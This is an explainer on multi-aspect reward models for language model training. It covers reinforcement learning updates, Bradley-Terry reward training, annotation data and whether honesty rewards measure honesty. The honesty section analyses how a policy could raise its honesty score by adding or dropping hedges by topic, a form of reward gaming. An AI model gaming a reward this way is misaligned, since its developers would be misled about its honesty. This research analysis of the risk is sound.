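# Learned reward models and computed metrics as parts of a multi-aspect reward for language models

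## What is a multi-aspect reward, and what are its two kinds of component?

A multi-aspect reward is a training signal for a language model that combines two or more scores, each for one aspect of the model's answers, such as honesty, relevance or length. Developers use it in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and an algorithm makes highly rated answers more likely. More often, the signal is a single score for overall quality from a reward model, a second model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

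The component scores of a multi-aspect reward come from two kinds of source. Some come from reward models that developers train on judgements of one dimension. Others come from applying a fixed procedure to the text, such as counting its tokens, which are the words and pieces of words that a language model reads and writes.

### Training a language model on a reward

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the recipe that OpenAI established in 2022 with InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Developers start with a model that can continue any text and train it on example answers until it responds to questions. They then collect comparisons, which are judgements that one of two answers to the same prompt is better, and use them to train a reward model that turns a prompt and an answer into a single number. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to train the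 language model to produce answers that the reward model scores more highly.

This last stage is a loop. The training program draws a prompt from a dataset, and the language model samples an answer one token at a time. In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy. Given a state (the prompt and the tokens written so far), it assigns a probability to every possible action (the next token). The answer ends when the policy produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The reward model scores the answer, the training program updates the policy's parameters, and the loop repeats with new prompts.

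The update has a simple core. For each token, the algorithm finds the change in the parameters that would make that token more probable in its place, and multiplies it by a number for how well things turned out:

change in parameters ∝ A × ∇ log π(token | prompt and earlier tokens)

Here π is the probability that the policy gave the token, and ∇ log π is the direction of change that would raise it. The update makes the token more likely in future if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. The raw reward could serve as A, but it makes updates noisy, so most algorithms first subtract a baseline, which is an estimate of the policy's expected reward. The difference, called the advantage, is how much better an action or an answer did than expected. For example, an answer with a reward of 0.4 has a positive advantage on a prompt where the policy usually gets 0.3, and a negative one where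 it usually gets 0.6.

The reward is only a stand-in for what the developers want, and a policy that follows it far enough can end up with text that scores well and reads badly. Most recipes for training on human preferences therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A frozen copy of that model computes the probabilities it would have given to the same tokens, and the penalty grows with the gap between the two sets of probabilities. The measure of the gap is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and the whole objective becomes

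average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

with β set by the developers. A large β keeps the policy close to where it began, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward. The penalty is no longer universal. Lambert notes that many training programs for reasoning models, which learn from problems with checkable solutions, now switch it off.

Algorithms differ mainly in how they estimate the expected reward used to calculate the advantage. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), used in the early work on human feedback, relies on a value model, another copy of the language model that predicts at every token how much reward the answer will go on to receive. In its simplest form, a token's advantage is the reward that followed minus the prediction at that point. In one of Lambert's illustrations, an answer receives a reward of 0.73 at its end. The value model had predicted 0.45 at the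 first token and 0.68 at the fourth, so their advantages are 0.28 and 0.05. PPO also limits each step by no longer counting a token once an update has moved its probability far enough in the desired direction. The method uses a lot of memory because the value model has to be held alongside the policy, the reward model and the frozen copy.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is popular for reasoning models, does without the value model. The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the group's own average serves as the expectation:

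advantage of an answer = (its reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose four answers to a prompt earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and the (population) standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. In the standard form, with one reward per answer, every token of an answer receives that answer's advantage, whether it is in a good sentence or a bad one. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, their advantages are zero, and the reward contributes nothing to the policy update for that prompt.

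### Why one score may be too coarse

A holistic reward is a single score for overall quality. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) use a small example to argue against relying on it alone, especially for long answers. Asked whether water boils quicker at high altitudes, the policy replies that it takes longer, which is false, and then explains that water boils at a lower temperature higher up, which is true. In the illustration, a holistic reward model gives the whole reply −0.35. With separate scores, each sentence gets +0.3 for relevance, the false one gets −0.5 for factuality, the true one gets +0.5, and the whole reply gets another +0.3 for completeness.

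The policy usually receives the holistic reward only at the last token, so a reward of −0.35 does not show which sentence is at fault, or whether the fault is a falsehood, a digression or an omission. Training on holistic rewards does work, and the differences may average out over many samples. But one number gives little information for finding the fault in an answer of several hundred tokens.

The people who supply the comparisons face a similar difficulty when, for example, one answer gets a date wrong and the other leaves out half of what the reader needs. Wu and colleagues found that their annotators agreed more often about particular kinds of error than about which answer was better overall, which they attributed to the more concrete definitions. Agreement on where an error began and ended was low, so they settled for judging whole sentences and clauses. Standards also depend on how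 a text will be used, as Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *ALARM*. One reader wants a concise summary and another a comprehensive one, and a literary translation differs from a technical one. A reward model compresses all of this into a single score. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of his course on the subject, lists helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, tone, format, length and taste among the things that go into that score, together with the annotators' culture and the interface they used.

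An aspect reward scores just one of these dimensions. A multi-aspect reward combines two or more aspect rewards, with or without a holistic reward. In principle, this gives the human or automated scorer a more definite question to answer and shows which dimension changed when the total changes.

A multi-aspect reward covers only the aspects its designers named, whereas a general comparison can also reflect qualities that nobody thought to list. Detailed feedback also takes more labour. Wu and colleagues report that both of their annotation tasks took a worker about six minutes per question, but the comparison task covered four answers and the error-marking task only one. Lambert describes such detailed feedback as richer, harder to collect and not much used in practice.

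### Where a score comes from and how often it pays

Lai and colleagues distinguish the two kinds of component in passing. Their method, ALARM, adds aspect rewards to a holistic reward once an answer's holistic score is high enough. They write that an aspect reward can come from a reward model trained on comparisons along a specific dimension, such as honesty, or can be a metric that a software toolkit calculates, such as token count. Either kind can have any density, from one reward per token to one for the whole sequence.

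A learned aspect reward is the output of a model trained on many judgements of the dimension in question. Two such models trained on different judgements will score the same answer differently, and each will sometimes be wrong even by the standard of the judgements it was trained on. The factuality model in the ALARM experiments, for example, classified 77.8 per cent of sentences correctly. A computed metric follows a fixed procedure and needs no judgements of the answers. A token counter, for example, counts tokens without error, but whether the count should be rewarded remains an open question.

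Reward density is how often reward arrives within an answer. A sequence-level reward arrives once, at the end. A segment-level reward arrives after each sentence or clause, and a token-level reward at every token. Learned models and software tools can each give reward once per answer or more often, and Lai and colleagues tried components of all four combinations.

| Source of the score | Paid once per answer | Paid within the answer |
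|---|---|---|
| Learned from judgements | Completeness model: one score for how fully the answer covers the needed information | Factuality model: +0.5 for each correct sentence, −0.5 for each wrong one |
| Computed from the text | Token count, divided by the average count in the training set | Grammar check with the tool LanguageTool: −1 for each token in error, 0 for the rest |

The examples are narrower than the definition, which mentions honesty although the experiments include no honesty model. The learned models for question answering come from Wu and colleagues. Two of them give rewards within the answer, per sentence or per clause but never per token, and both are error detectors trained on marked mistakes. A model that detects false claims in a sentence differs from one that ranks two answers by honesty, but both count as learned aspect rewards here because both rest on judgements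 of a single dimension.

The independence of source and density is even clearer when the source stays fixed and only the density changes. Wu and colleagues did this with Perspective, a toxicity classifier trained on millions of human-labelled examples, which gives a text a score between 0 and 1. In one training run, the policy received a single reward at the end, equal to 1 minus the toxicity of the complete answer. In another, it received a reward after every sentence, equal to the toxicity of the text before that sentence minus the toxicity of the text including it. When the sentence rewards are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, so the total differs from the end-of-answer reward only by a constant.

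Scores for single sentences can also be combined into a score for a whole answer. Lai and colleagues compared whole answers by their factuality rate, the share of an answer's sentences that the model marked correct. Some scores apply only to complete texts. The toolkit in their translation experiments calculates readability this way, so a single token has no readability score to use as a reward.

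Components of different density can still enter one sum. In the scheme of Wu and colleagues, the reward at token t is

r(t) = w₁R₁(t) + w₂R₂(t) + … − β log [π(t) ÷ π₀(t)]

where each R is the score that one aspect pays at that token, each w is the weight that the designers give the aspect, and the last term is the drift penalty for that token, with π₀ for the probability under the starting model. A factuality score is zero everywhere except at the last token of a sentence. A completeness score is zero everywhere except at the last token of the answer. The original scheme has only learned models in the sum, but nothing in the formula depends on where a score came from, and a grammar check or a token count fits into it just as well.

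### Four answers to one question

Such scores are difficult to combine. Suppose a policy writes four answers to the same question. Each answer gets one score for honesty from a learned model and one for length from a counter.

| Answer | Honesty score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 200 |
| B | 0.4 | 600 |
| C | 0.3 | 300 |
| D | 0.5 | 500 |

On honesty alone, answer D should earn the highest reward. If the designers also want short answers, D still beats B because it is more honest and shorter, but A or C could beat D because each is shorter, though less honest. If the designers want longer answers, A and C are ruled out, and the choice is between D and B, which is slightly less honest and a hundred tokens longer. In either case, the two columns aren't enough to pick the best answer, because someone still has to decide whether to reward or penalize length and how many tokens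 a tenth of a point of honesty is worth.

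## How is a reward model trained to judge one dimension from comparisons?

Developers train a reward model to score one dimension, such as honesty, using many pairs of answers labeled to show which answer is more honest. To create these pairs, they define the dimension, sample answers to a set of prompts, and have people or another language model compare the answers on that dimension alone. They then replace a language model's output layer with one that gives a single number, and train the model until it tends to score the preferred answers higher. Finally, they test it on pairs held out of training.

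### Collecting the comparisons

The definition of a dimension has to tell annotators what to count and what to ignore. For its Llama 2 family of language models, Meta collected one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for safety. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) define helpfulness as how well an answer fulfils the request and provides the information asked for. Instructions for making a bomb can be helpful in this sense and still break the safety guidelines. If Meta had asked only which answer was better, each annotator would have had to decide whether helpfulness or safety mattered more.

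Annotators who compare responses overall need rules for trade-offs. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) told annotators to put instruction-following first, then correctness, formatting and clarity, and to prefer the shorter answer if everything else was equal. Annotators who label a single dimension don't need such a ranking, but they do need to know which errors belong to that dimension. Wu and colleagues allowed only one type of error per stretch of text and gave irrelevance priority, so annotators could mark an irrelevant falsehood as irrelevant without checking whether it was false.

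A reward model's score can reflect any criterion in the annotators' instructions. For the larger dataset in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked annotators with software experience to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained on these code comparisons alone picked the better answer in only 54.8 per cent of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, a benchmark that judges answers by correctness alone. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The researchers suggest that the difference in criteria explains the low accuracy.

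The answers compared usually come from the policy or from similar models. Meta's annotators wrote a prompt and saw two answers from different variants of the chat model, sampled with different amounts of randomness to make the answers less alike. Meta collected new batches of comparisons every week because a reward model loses accuracy when the policy starts to write answers unlike those in the training data. It collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in total.

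It also matters whether the two answers differ on the dimension being judged. In Meta's safety data, the preferred answer was safe and the other unsafe in only 18 per cent of pairs. Both were safe in 47 per cent and both unsafe in 35 per cent, so in those pairs the annotator had to choose based on a finer difference in safety or on something else, such as helpfulness. Meta also left out every pair in which the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because it believed that people would prefer the safer answer. The labels therefore reflect the developers' view of safety as well as the annotators' choices.

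A language model can replace the human annotator. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model samples two answers and the same model or another one judges them. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *RMBoost*, argue that such judges make many of their errors when they have to weigh several aspects at once, which would be a reason to ask about one dimension at a time. An earlier method, RLCD, uses no judge. It generates one answer with a prompt that encourages a quality and the other with a prompt that discourages it, then labels the first as preferred.

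RMBoost also fixes the label in advance, but it starts from an ordinary answer. The model then rewrites that answer to be better or worse on named aspects. In one example, it makes a summary worse in coverage and accuracy. This should reduce labelling errors, but the second answer is no longer one the policy would normally write. Shen and colleagues accept this shift in exchange for cleaner labels. When the dimension is narrow, the reward model may also learn to recognize signs of deliberate damage, such as a missing final sentence, instead of the quality itself.

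### Turning comparisons into scores

A language model's output layer takes the model's internal summary of the text, which is a long list of numbers, and turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Llama 2 has about 32,000 of them. To make a reward model, developers replace this layer with one that has a single output:

score = w · h(prompt, answer)

Here h is the list of numbers that the model has computed by the end of the answer, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The layer multiplies each number in h by the matching weight in w and adds up the results. Training adjusts both w and the model that computes h. Meta started from a version of the chat model so that the reward model would have the same knowledge. A reward model with less knowledge might reward invented facts that it could not detect.

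The Bradley-Terry model links the scores to the comparisons. It assumes that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), with σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any difference into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5, and a growing lead brings the probability closer to 1. Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice:

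loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer)

Suppose the model gives answer A an honesty score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The predicted chance that an annotator finds A more honest is then σ(1.2 − 0.2) = 0.731. If the annotator chose A, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the annotator chose B, which the model gave a probability of only 0.269, the loss is −log 0.269 = 1.313.

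The loss also determines how strongly each label changes the score difference. The size of its slope with respect to that difference is 1 minus the model's probability for the annotator's choice, which is 0.269 for the first label and 0.731 for the reversed one. The less probable label therefore has 2.7 times as strong an effect, which helps correct the model when it is wrong but also makes annotator mistakes more harmful.

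If annotators always chose A in pairs of this kind, the loss would keep falling as the gap between the two scores widened, reaching 0.007 at a difference of 5. If only 73.1 per cent of annotators choose A, the average loss is lowest at a difference of exactly 1 and rises beyond that. The gap thus reflects how consistently people preferred one answer, which may not match how much better it was. A small lapse in honesty that everyone notices can produce a larger gap than a serious one that annotators dispute.

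To capture the size of the difference, developers can ask for it. Meta's annotators marked their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better or unsure, and the team built this into the loss as a margin m:

loss = −log σ(score of preferred answer − score of rejected answer − m)

Wang and colleagues, whose annotators used three strengths of preference, instead multiplied the ordinary loss by m, with m = 1 for "slightly better" and m = 3 for "much better". If A scores 1 higher than B and the annotator called A much better, the loss is 2.127 with a margin of 3 and 0.940 with multiplication by 3. The margin pushes the model towards a score difference larger than 3, while multiplication has the same effect as showing the model the pair three times.

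### Why the scores have no zero point

Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives A 6.2 and B 5.2. The difference is still 1, so the probability is still 0.731 and the loss is still 0.313, or 1.313 with the label reversed. The comparison therefore gives no reason to prefer the old scores to the new ones.

The constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, because every comparison is between two answers to the same prompt. If c(prompt) is any number that depends on the prompt alone, then

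new score = old score + c(prompt)

fits all the comparisons exactly as well as before. An honesty score of 1.2 therefore doesn't mean that an answer is honest. It means that the model rates the answer above another answer to the same prompt that scored 0.2, and both may be false. Nor does an answer with 1.2 on one prompt have to be more honest than an answer with 0.8 on another.

Scores can look strange for this reason. Wang and colleagues report that their best HelpSteer2 model scored the answers in a standard benchmark between −33.50 and 2.654. A rule such as "accept every answer above zero" would be arbitrary for such a model unless its developers set the threshold using other data.

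The missing zero point matters less in algorithms that compare answers to the same prompt. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels c(prompt). In PPO, the value model has to learn the offset as part of its prediction.

### Testing on held-out pairs: Llama 2's two reward models

The standard test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out comparisons, the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. Touvron and colleagues held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch and tested both reward models on both dimensions. The figures are percentages of pairs.

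| Held-out comparisons | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 64.5 | 62.8 |
| Helpfulness | 56.2 | 63.2 |

Accuracy varies widely around these averages. On safety, the safety model was right in 94.3 per cent of the pairs where the annotator had called one answer significantly better, and in 55.3 per cent of those marked negligibly better or unsure. A reward model's average accuracy thus depends heavily on how many close pairs the test contains, so accuracies from different test sets are hard to compare.

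Each model learned from both helpfulness and safety data. The helpfulness model trained on all of Meta's helpfulness comparisons, plus equal parts of data sampled from its safety comparisons and from public datasets. The safety model trained on Meta's safety comparisons and on public harmlessness comparisons from the AI company Anthropic, with helpfulness data making up a tenth of the mixture. The helpfulness data was especially useful for pairs in which both answers were safe, because safety alone often gives little reason to prefer either one. These pairs were the largest group in the safety data. A policy trained on the resulting score may therefore earn a higher "safety" reward for being more helpful, even when its answers are no safer.

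Touvron and colleagues trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety because the two sometimes conflict, and a single model would also have to learn to tell hostile prompts from harmless ones. Each model did best on its own dimension, which they attribute partly to this conflict, but a model trained on more data of one kind should do better on that kind anyway. The test doesn't show that the split improved accuracy, because it compares the two models with each other and not with one model trained on both datasets. On safety, the safety model led the helpfulness model by only 1.7 percentage points.

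### Ratings and marked errors

Developers can also ask for a rating. In the original HelpSteer2 data, annotators graded each answer on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model learns such ratings by regression, which minimizes the squared error:

loss = (score − rating)²

Training on ratings, unlike training on comparisons, fixes the zero point of a model's scores. If an annotator rates an answer 4 for helpfulness, on a scale from 0 (not helpful at all) to 4 (perfectly helpful), and the model predicts 3.2, the squared-error loss is 0.64. Adding 5 to the prediction raises the loss to 17.64. Developers can therefore use the scores to discard every answer below a chosen level, whatever its prompt.

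Ratings are coarser than comparisons. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators who compared them directly still showed a consistent preference in 45.5 per cent of cases. Developers can turn ratings into comparisons by treating the higher-rated answer as preferred, but Wang and colleagues found in early experiments that Bradley-Terry models trained on such pairs did relatively poorly.

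A third kind of label marks where an error occurs. The annotator highlights the faulty words, and the reward model learns to classify each sentence or clause as faulty or not. Its output has a natural zero point, since an error is either present or absent, and it shows where the error is. But this kind of label suits only dimensions that break down into local errors. Annotators can't highlight missing information, so Wu and colleagues treated it as a property of the whole answer.

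Wang and colleagues collected comparisons for prompts and answers that already had ratings, to find out whether comparisons or ratings train better reward models. Every model they tested started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. The scores are accuracies on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Regression on all five ratings | 92.4 |
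| Regression on helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, direction of preference only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness, then Bradley-Terry multiplied by strength | 93.7 |

The best regression model and the best Bradley-Terry model trained from scratch differ by 0.3 points, or roughly nine pairs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the labels matters little as long as the training uses all the information in them, including the strength of each preference. Training on one kind of label and then the other worked better than training on either alone.

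This is good evidence about general quality but weaker evidence about narrow dimensions. The comparisons recorded overall preference, which had a correlation of 0.90 with the difference between two answers' helpfulness ratings. RewardBench has also become less informative. By the time of *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the best models scored above 95 per cent on it, and researchers had found flaws in it. In its mathematics pairs, for example, the preferred answers put the result in a box and the rejected ones did not, so a model could choose correctly from the format alone.

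The same group also tested reward models that keep the ordinary output layer and write out a judgement in words. In the HelpSteer2 experiments, models that explained which answer was better, or only named it, reached at most 90.0 per cent. With the larger dataset and a starting model trained for reasoning, the best written-judgement models overtook the best Bradley-Terry model, scoring 84.2 per cent against 82.4 on RM-Bench, a harder successor to RewardBench. But each written judgement needed more than 100 times as much computation, a serious drawback when a policy generates many thousands of answers during training.

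### Training on both kinds of label at once

Detailed ratings are scarcer than comparisons, because they take more work to collect. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, address the shortage with a model that has two output layers. One gives an overall score and learns from comparisons. The other gives a score for each attribute, such as correctness or verbosity, and learns from ratings. Both read the same internal summary h, and the training loss is the sum of their two losses:

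loss = −log σ(overall score of preferred − overall score of rejected) + ‖attribute scores − ratings‖²

The second term is the squared error summed over the attributes. The two datasets need not contain the same prompts or answers. An example from either dataset changes the shared part of the model and so affects both output layers.

Each output scored higher than it did when trained alone. With 40,000 comparisons and the HelpSteer2 ratings, a two-billion-parameter model's overall score rose from 64.2 to 71.0 per cent on RewardBench. The average of the attribute scores gained more, rising in a seven-billion-parameter model from 66.0 to 79.9 per cent on RewardBench and from 52.0 to 64.4 on RM-Bench. Zhang and colleagues also report that a seven-billion-parameter version slightly outperformed a model ten times its size trained on the same ratings, by 89.0 to 88.8. The smaller model was also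 trained on the 40,000 comparisons, so the two differed in data as well as method.

They also give a theoretical reason why the overall score should carry information about the attributes. If average attribute ratings tend to rise with overall quality, then under some technical conditions

average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε

where c and ε are constants that depend on the data and c is not negative. A high overall score then guarantees a minimum for the average of the attributes, although a large ε makes the guarantee weak. It guarantees nothing for any single attribute. An answer could reach the minimum with high marks for coherence and a low one for correctness.

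The experiments have the same limitation for a multi-aspect reward. They test whether the average attribute score predicts which answer is better overall, but not whether the correctness score predicts which answer is more correct. Joint training might improve the overall prediction while pulling the individual scores closer to general preference, which would make them less useful as separate components. Zhang and colleagues also trained policies on the joint model and found that quality, as measured by another reward model rather than by human judgement, kept rising in a setting where it eventually fell with an ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

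### Three error models and an overall one

Wu and colleagues trained separate models for relevance, factuality and completeness, and a fourth on comparisons of overall quality for contrast. All four started from Longformer, a small language model that processes long texts but doesn't generate text. To train the relevance and factuality models, they inserted a marker before each segment of an answer, and the model learned to predict at each marker whether the segment contained an error. The factuality model also received the source passages. The relevance model received only the question and the answer, because they considered relevance independent of the sources. Each segment scored −1 if the model predicted an error and +1 if it didn't, before weighting.

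Annotators did not have to fact-check text they marked as irrelevant, so a sentence marked as irrelevant could contain unmarked factual errors. The team therefore left such sentences out of the factuality model's training data unless they also contained a marked factual error. This gave the model little chance to learn about falsehoods in irrelevant text.

| Model | Test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
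| Relevance | Does this clause contain an error? | 69.6 |
| Factuality | Does this sentence contain an error? | 77.8 |
| Completeness | Which of two answers leaves out less? | 70.9 |
| Overall preference | Which of two answers did the annotator prefer? | 57.2 |

Factuality may seem the easier of the two classification tasks partly because most sentences had no factual errors. In the training data, always answering "no error" would have been right for 68 per cent of sentences on factuality but only 52 per cent of clauses on relevance. If the test data had a similar balance, the relevance model beat this baseline by about 17 percentage points and the factuality model by about 10.

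The researchers also examined a sample of 20 mistakes from each of these two models. All of the sampled relevance mistakes involved background information that the reader may not need, which is debatable. The factuality model often failed on sentences that summarized a passage in new words. It did better on the most common kind of factual error, a direct answer with an invented or misplaced fact, catching more than 80 per cent of those.

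The figures of 70.9 and 57.2 aren't directly comparable, though Wu and colleagues take the gap between them as support for the view that overall quality is more ambiguous and subjective to judge. People compared answers directly for overall quality but not for completeness. Instead, annotators marked what was missing from a single answer and wrote a corrected version. A program then matched each clause of the corrected version to the most similar sentence in the source passages, did the same for four new answers from the policy, and paired up the four according to how well their matched sentences overlapped with those of the correction.

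The completeness labels therefore came from a formula, applied consistently. A reward model can learn such a rule more easily than the choices of people who sometimes change their minds. If a model identified the truly better answer in 70.9 per cent of pairs, and just under a third of the human labels were wrong at random, its measured accuracy would be about 57 per cent. Label noise on that scale could account for the whole gap, even if the overall model's task were no harder. The amount of data can't easily explain the gap, because the overall model had 14,981 training pairs and the completeness model only 6,821.

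### Are judgements of one dimension more reliable?

In Wu and colleagues' study, comparing answers and marking errors took the same time per question, less than half of the roughly fifteen minutes needed to write an answer from scratch. Across the training questions, the comparison task produced the 14,981 pairs. Error marking produced 15,438 labels for the relevance of clauses and 5,011 for the factuality of sentences, as well as the corrected answers used for the completeness data. Error marking therefore took no more time per usable label than comparison, although a label on one clause carries a different amount of information from a choice between two whole answers.

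Wu and colleagues had two people annotate the same answer to each of 300 questions. They agreed on relevance for 83 per cent of clauses, on factuality for 92 per cent of sentences and on completeness for 85 per cent of answers. Annotators judged 75 per cent of answers incomplete, and two people giving that verdict at random at the same rate would agree by chance 62.5 per cent of the time. On that assumption, the observed 85 per cent is 60 per cent of the way from chance to perfect agreement. The 15 annotators were also selected, after about 70 attempts at a qualifying task.

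The HelpSteer projects measured agreement with a weighted Cohen's kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For overall comparisons in HelpSteer2, kappa was initially 0.489. Wang and colleagues then kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped pairs where even these were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Leaving out pairs with no clear winner raised it to 0.878. The 40,476 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, from more than 6,400 annotators, reached 0.890 after similar filtering. Removing disagreements increases kappa, so the high values reflect the filtering more than the difficulty of the question.

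The corresponding value for HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings was lower, at 0.791. This difference does not establish that overall comparisons are more reliable than judgements of a single dimension, because one figure is for choices between two answers and the other is for grades given to separate answers, the filtering differed, and helpfulness is nearly as broad as overall quality. The agreement figures from Wu and colleagues are plain percentages from another task, so they don't show which is more reliable either.

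A fair test would have the same people judge the same pairs twice, once overall and once on a single dimension, and would report agreement before any filtering. The result may well depend on the dimension, since it is easier for two people to check a date against a source than to agree on whether a piece of background is relevant. Even high agreement would not show that the annotators had judged the intended dimension. If they all mistake a confident tone for honesty, their labels will be consistent, but the reward model will learn to score confidence instead of honesty.

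## Does a reward model trained on honesty comparisons measure honesty?

A reward model trained on honesty comparisons measures honesty only in part, because it learns from what raters can observe. A rater comparing two answers can check whether the claims are true and notice how confident they sound, but cannot see whether the model that wrote them believes them.

### Three things an honesty label can mean

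An honesty label on a language model's statement can record truth (the statement fits the facts), sincerity (the speaker believes it) or calibration (the stated confidence fits what the speaker knows). For example, "The Eiffel Tower certainly opened in 1889" is true, but a speaker who believed that the tower opened in 1887 would be lying by saying it, and a speaker who had guessed the year would be overstating their confidence.

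A rater with a reliable reference can determine whether a statement is true without knowing anything about the speaker. The statement alone doesn't show whether the speaker is sincere, because it reads the same whether or not the speaker believes it. Philosophers and researchers dispute whether language models have beliefs. If they do, evidence of what a model believes has to come from elsewhere, such as its internal activity or its answers to the same question in other settings.

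Raters can judge calibration only roughly, because it is a property of many answers together. A speaker who claims to be 70 per cent sure is well calibrated if about 70 per cent of such claims turn out to be right. A rater who sees a single answer can object to the word "certainly" in front of a falsehood, but learns very little from a wrong answer given with 70 per cent confidence, because a well-calibrated speaker gets about three in ten such answers wrong.

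### What UltraFeedback asks its judge to rate

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) produced *UltraFeedback*, a widely used set of AI ratings that includes honesty scores. They collected 63,967 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and asked GPT-4 to score the answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They gave GPT-4 all four answers at once, with a description of what each score meant, and required it to give reasons for its scores. Developers can train on these ratings directly or turn them into comparisons.

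The dataset distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A truthful answer is grounded in the instruction and in real-world knowledge, and does not contradict itself. An honest model knows what it does and doesn't know and expresses uncertainty accordingly, which is a definition of calibration. To assess honesty, Cui and colleagues used two sets of questions with reference answers, so that GPT-4 could judge whether the uncertainty expressed in an answer matched its accuracy.

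The models that wrote the answers also received instructions about how to behave. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), which reuses these prompts, reprints an instruction to express uncertainty with "weakeners such as 'I guess', 'I suppose', 'probably', and 'perhaps'". Only the writing models received this instruction, but it meant that the judge rated answers in which honesty took the form of a few stock phrases.

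The reference answers help GPT-4 when it rates, but an ordinary reward model sees only the prompt and the answer. It has to predict the rating from its own knowledge of the subject and from the wording. Suppose the judge gives 5 to a confident right answer, 4 to a hedged right one, 3 to a hedged wrong one and 1 to a confident wrong one. On a difficult topic, half the answers in the training data are right, whether hedged or not, and the reward model can't tell which half. Its best predictions are then the averages:

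confident: 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.0

hedged: 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 3 = 3.5

A policy now gains half a point by adding "I think" to every answer on that topic, including those it could give with certainty. On an easy topic, where 90 per cent of answers are right, confident answers average 4.6 and hedged ones 3.9, so the policy gains by dropping its hedges, even from guesses. In both cases it can raise its honesty score just by learning which tone to use on each topic. A reward model with more factual knowledge would reduce these gains, but no reward model has exactly the same knowledge as the policy.

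When they built a reward model from the ratings, Cui and colleagues averaged the four aspects into one score and checked it against people's overall preferences. They did not test the honesty scores separately, so their results don't show whether the honesty ratings track calibration.

### What an honesty instruction does to style

UltraFeedback assigned its instructions to the answering models at random, so it can also be used to test how an instruction to be honest affects the way models write. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used it to study constructions that set a claim against a rejected alternative. They compared about 256,000 answers by type of instruction, controlling for answer length, model and question source. The table shows the percentage change in the odds that an answer contains a given construction under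 each instruction, compared with an instruction to be helpful.

| Construction | Honesty instruction | Truthfulness instruction | Instruction to state a confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| "rather than" | +15 | +8 | −15 |
| "not X but Y" | +34 | −3 | −7 |
| "instead of" | +13 | +7 | −21 |
| "not only … but" | −32 | −16 | −28 |

Under the honesty instruction, models corrected or disowned claims more often and amplified them less. An instruction to state a confidence level, which targets calibration more directly, did not make any of the four constructions more frequent. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that naming a stronger claim and disowning it is an easy way to look calibrated. A sentence such as "this is a hypothesis rather than a proven mechanism" sounds careful regardless of what the writer knows.

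If reward models favour sentences with a "rather than" clause, a policy can learn to produce them. The researchers used four public reward models to score 424 sentences from scientific papers, both as written and with the "rather than" clause replaced by another clause of about the same length. Each model preferred the original in 67 to 71 per cent of cases. However, these models were trained for general quality, and the replacement also changed the sentence's content.

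Other results in the study weaken the link to training. In UltraFeedback, "rather than" made almost no difference to the odds that GPT-4 preferred an answer, but in HelpSteer2 it raised the odds that human raters preferred one by 37 per cent. Tülu 3, an open model trained partly on AI judgements that include honesty, used the phrase no more often at the end of training than before the preference stage. The effects of telling models to be honest are small and come from 2023 models. They may also differ from the effects of rewarding models for honesty.

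The wording of the honesty instruction is also in some doubt. *ActiveUltraFeedback* prints the instruction to use hedges under "Truthfulness" and the instruction never to invent facts under "Honesty", the reverse of UltraFeedback's definitions. This may be a mistake in one appendix. But if the released data carry the same labels, the first column of the table shows the effect of telling the model not to invent facts, and the second shows the effect of telling it to hedge.

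### One honesty score among nineteen

In a reward model with several labelled outputs, the honesty score may be less separate than it appears. The best example is ArmoRM, introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024). It gives 19 scores, including honesty, safety, helpfulness and verbosity, and a small network combines them into a total using weights that depend on the prompt. Its developers froze an eight-billion-parameter reward model already trained on general comparisons, then fitted a new output layer to ratings on each dimension k, with a separate list of weights wₖ for each. All 19 scores are computed from the frozen model's internal summary h. The honesty score can therefore use only distinctions that h already contains, and h comes from training on overall preference.

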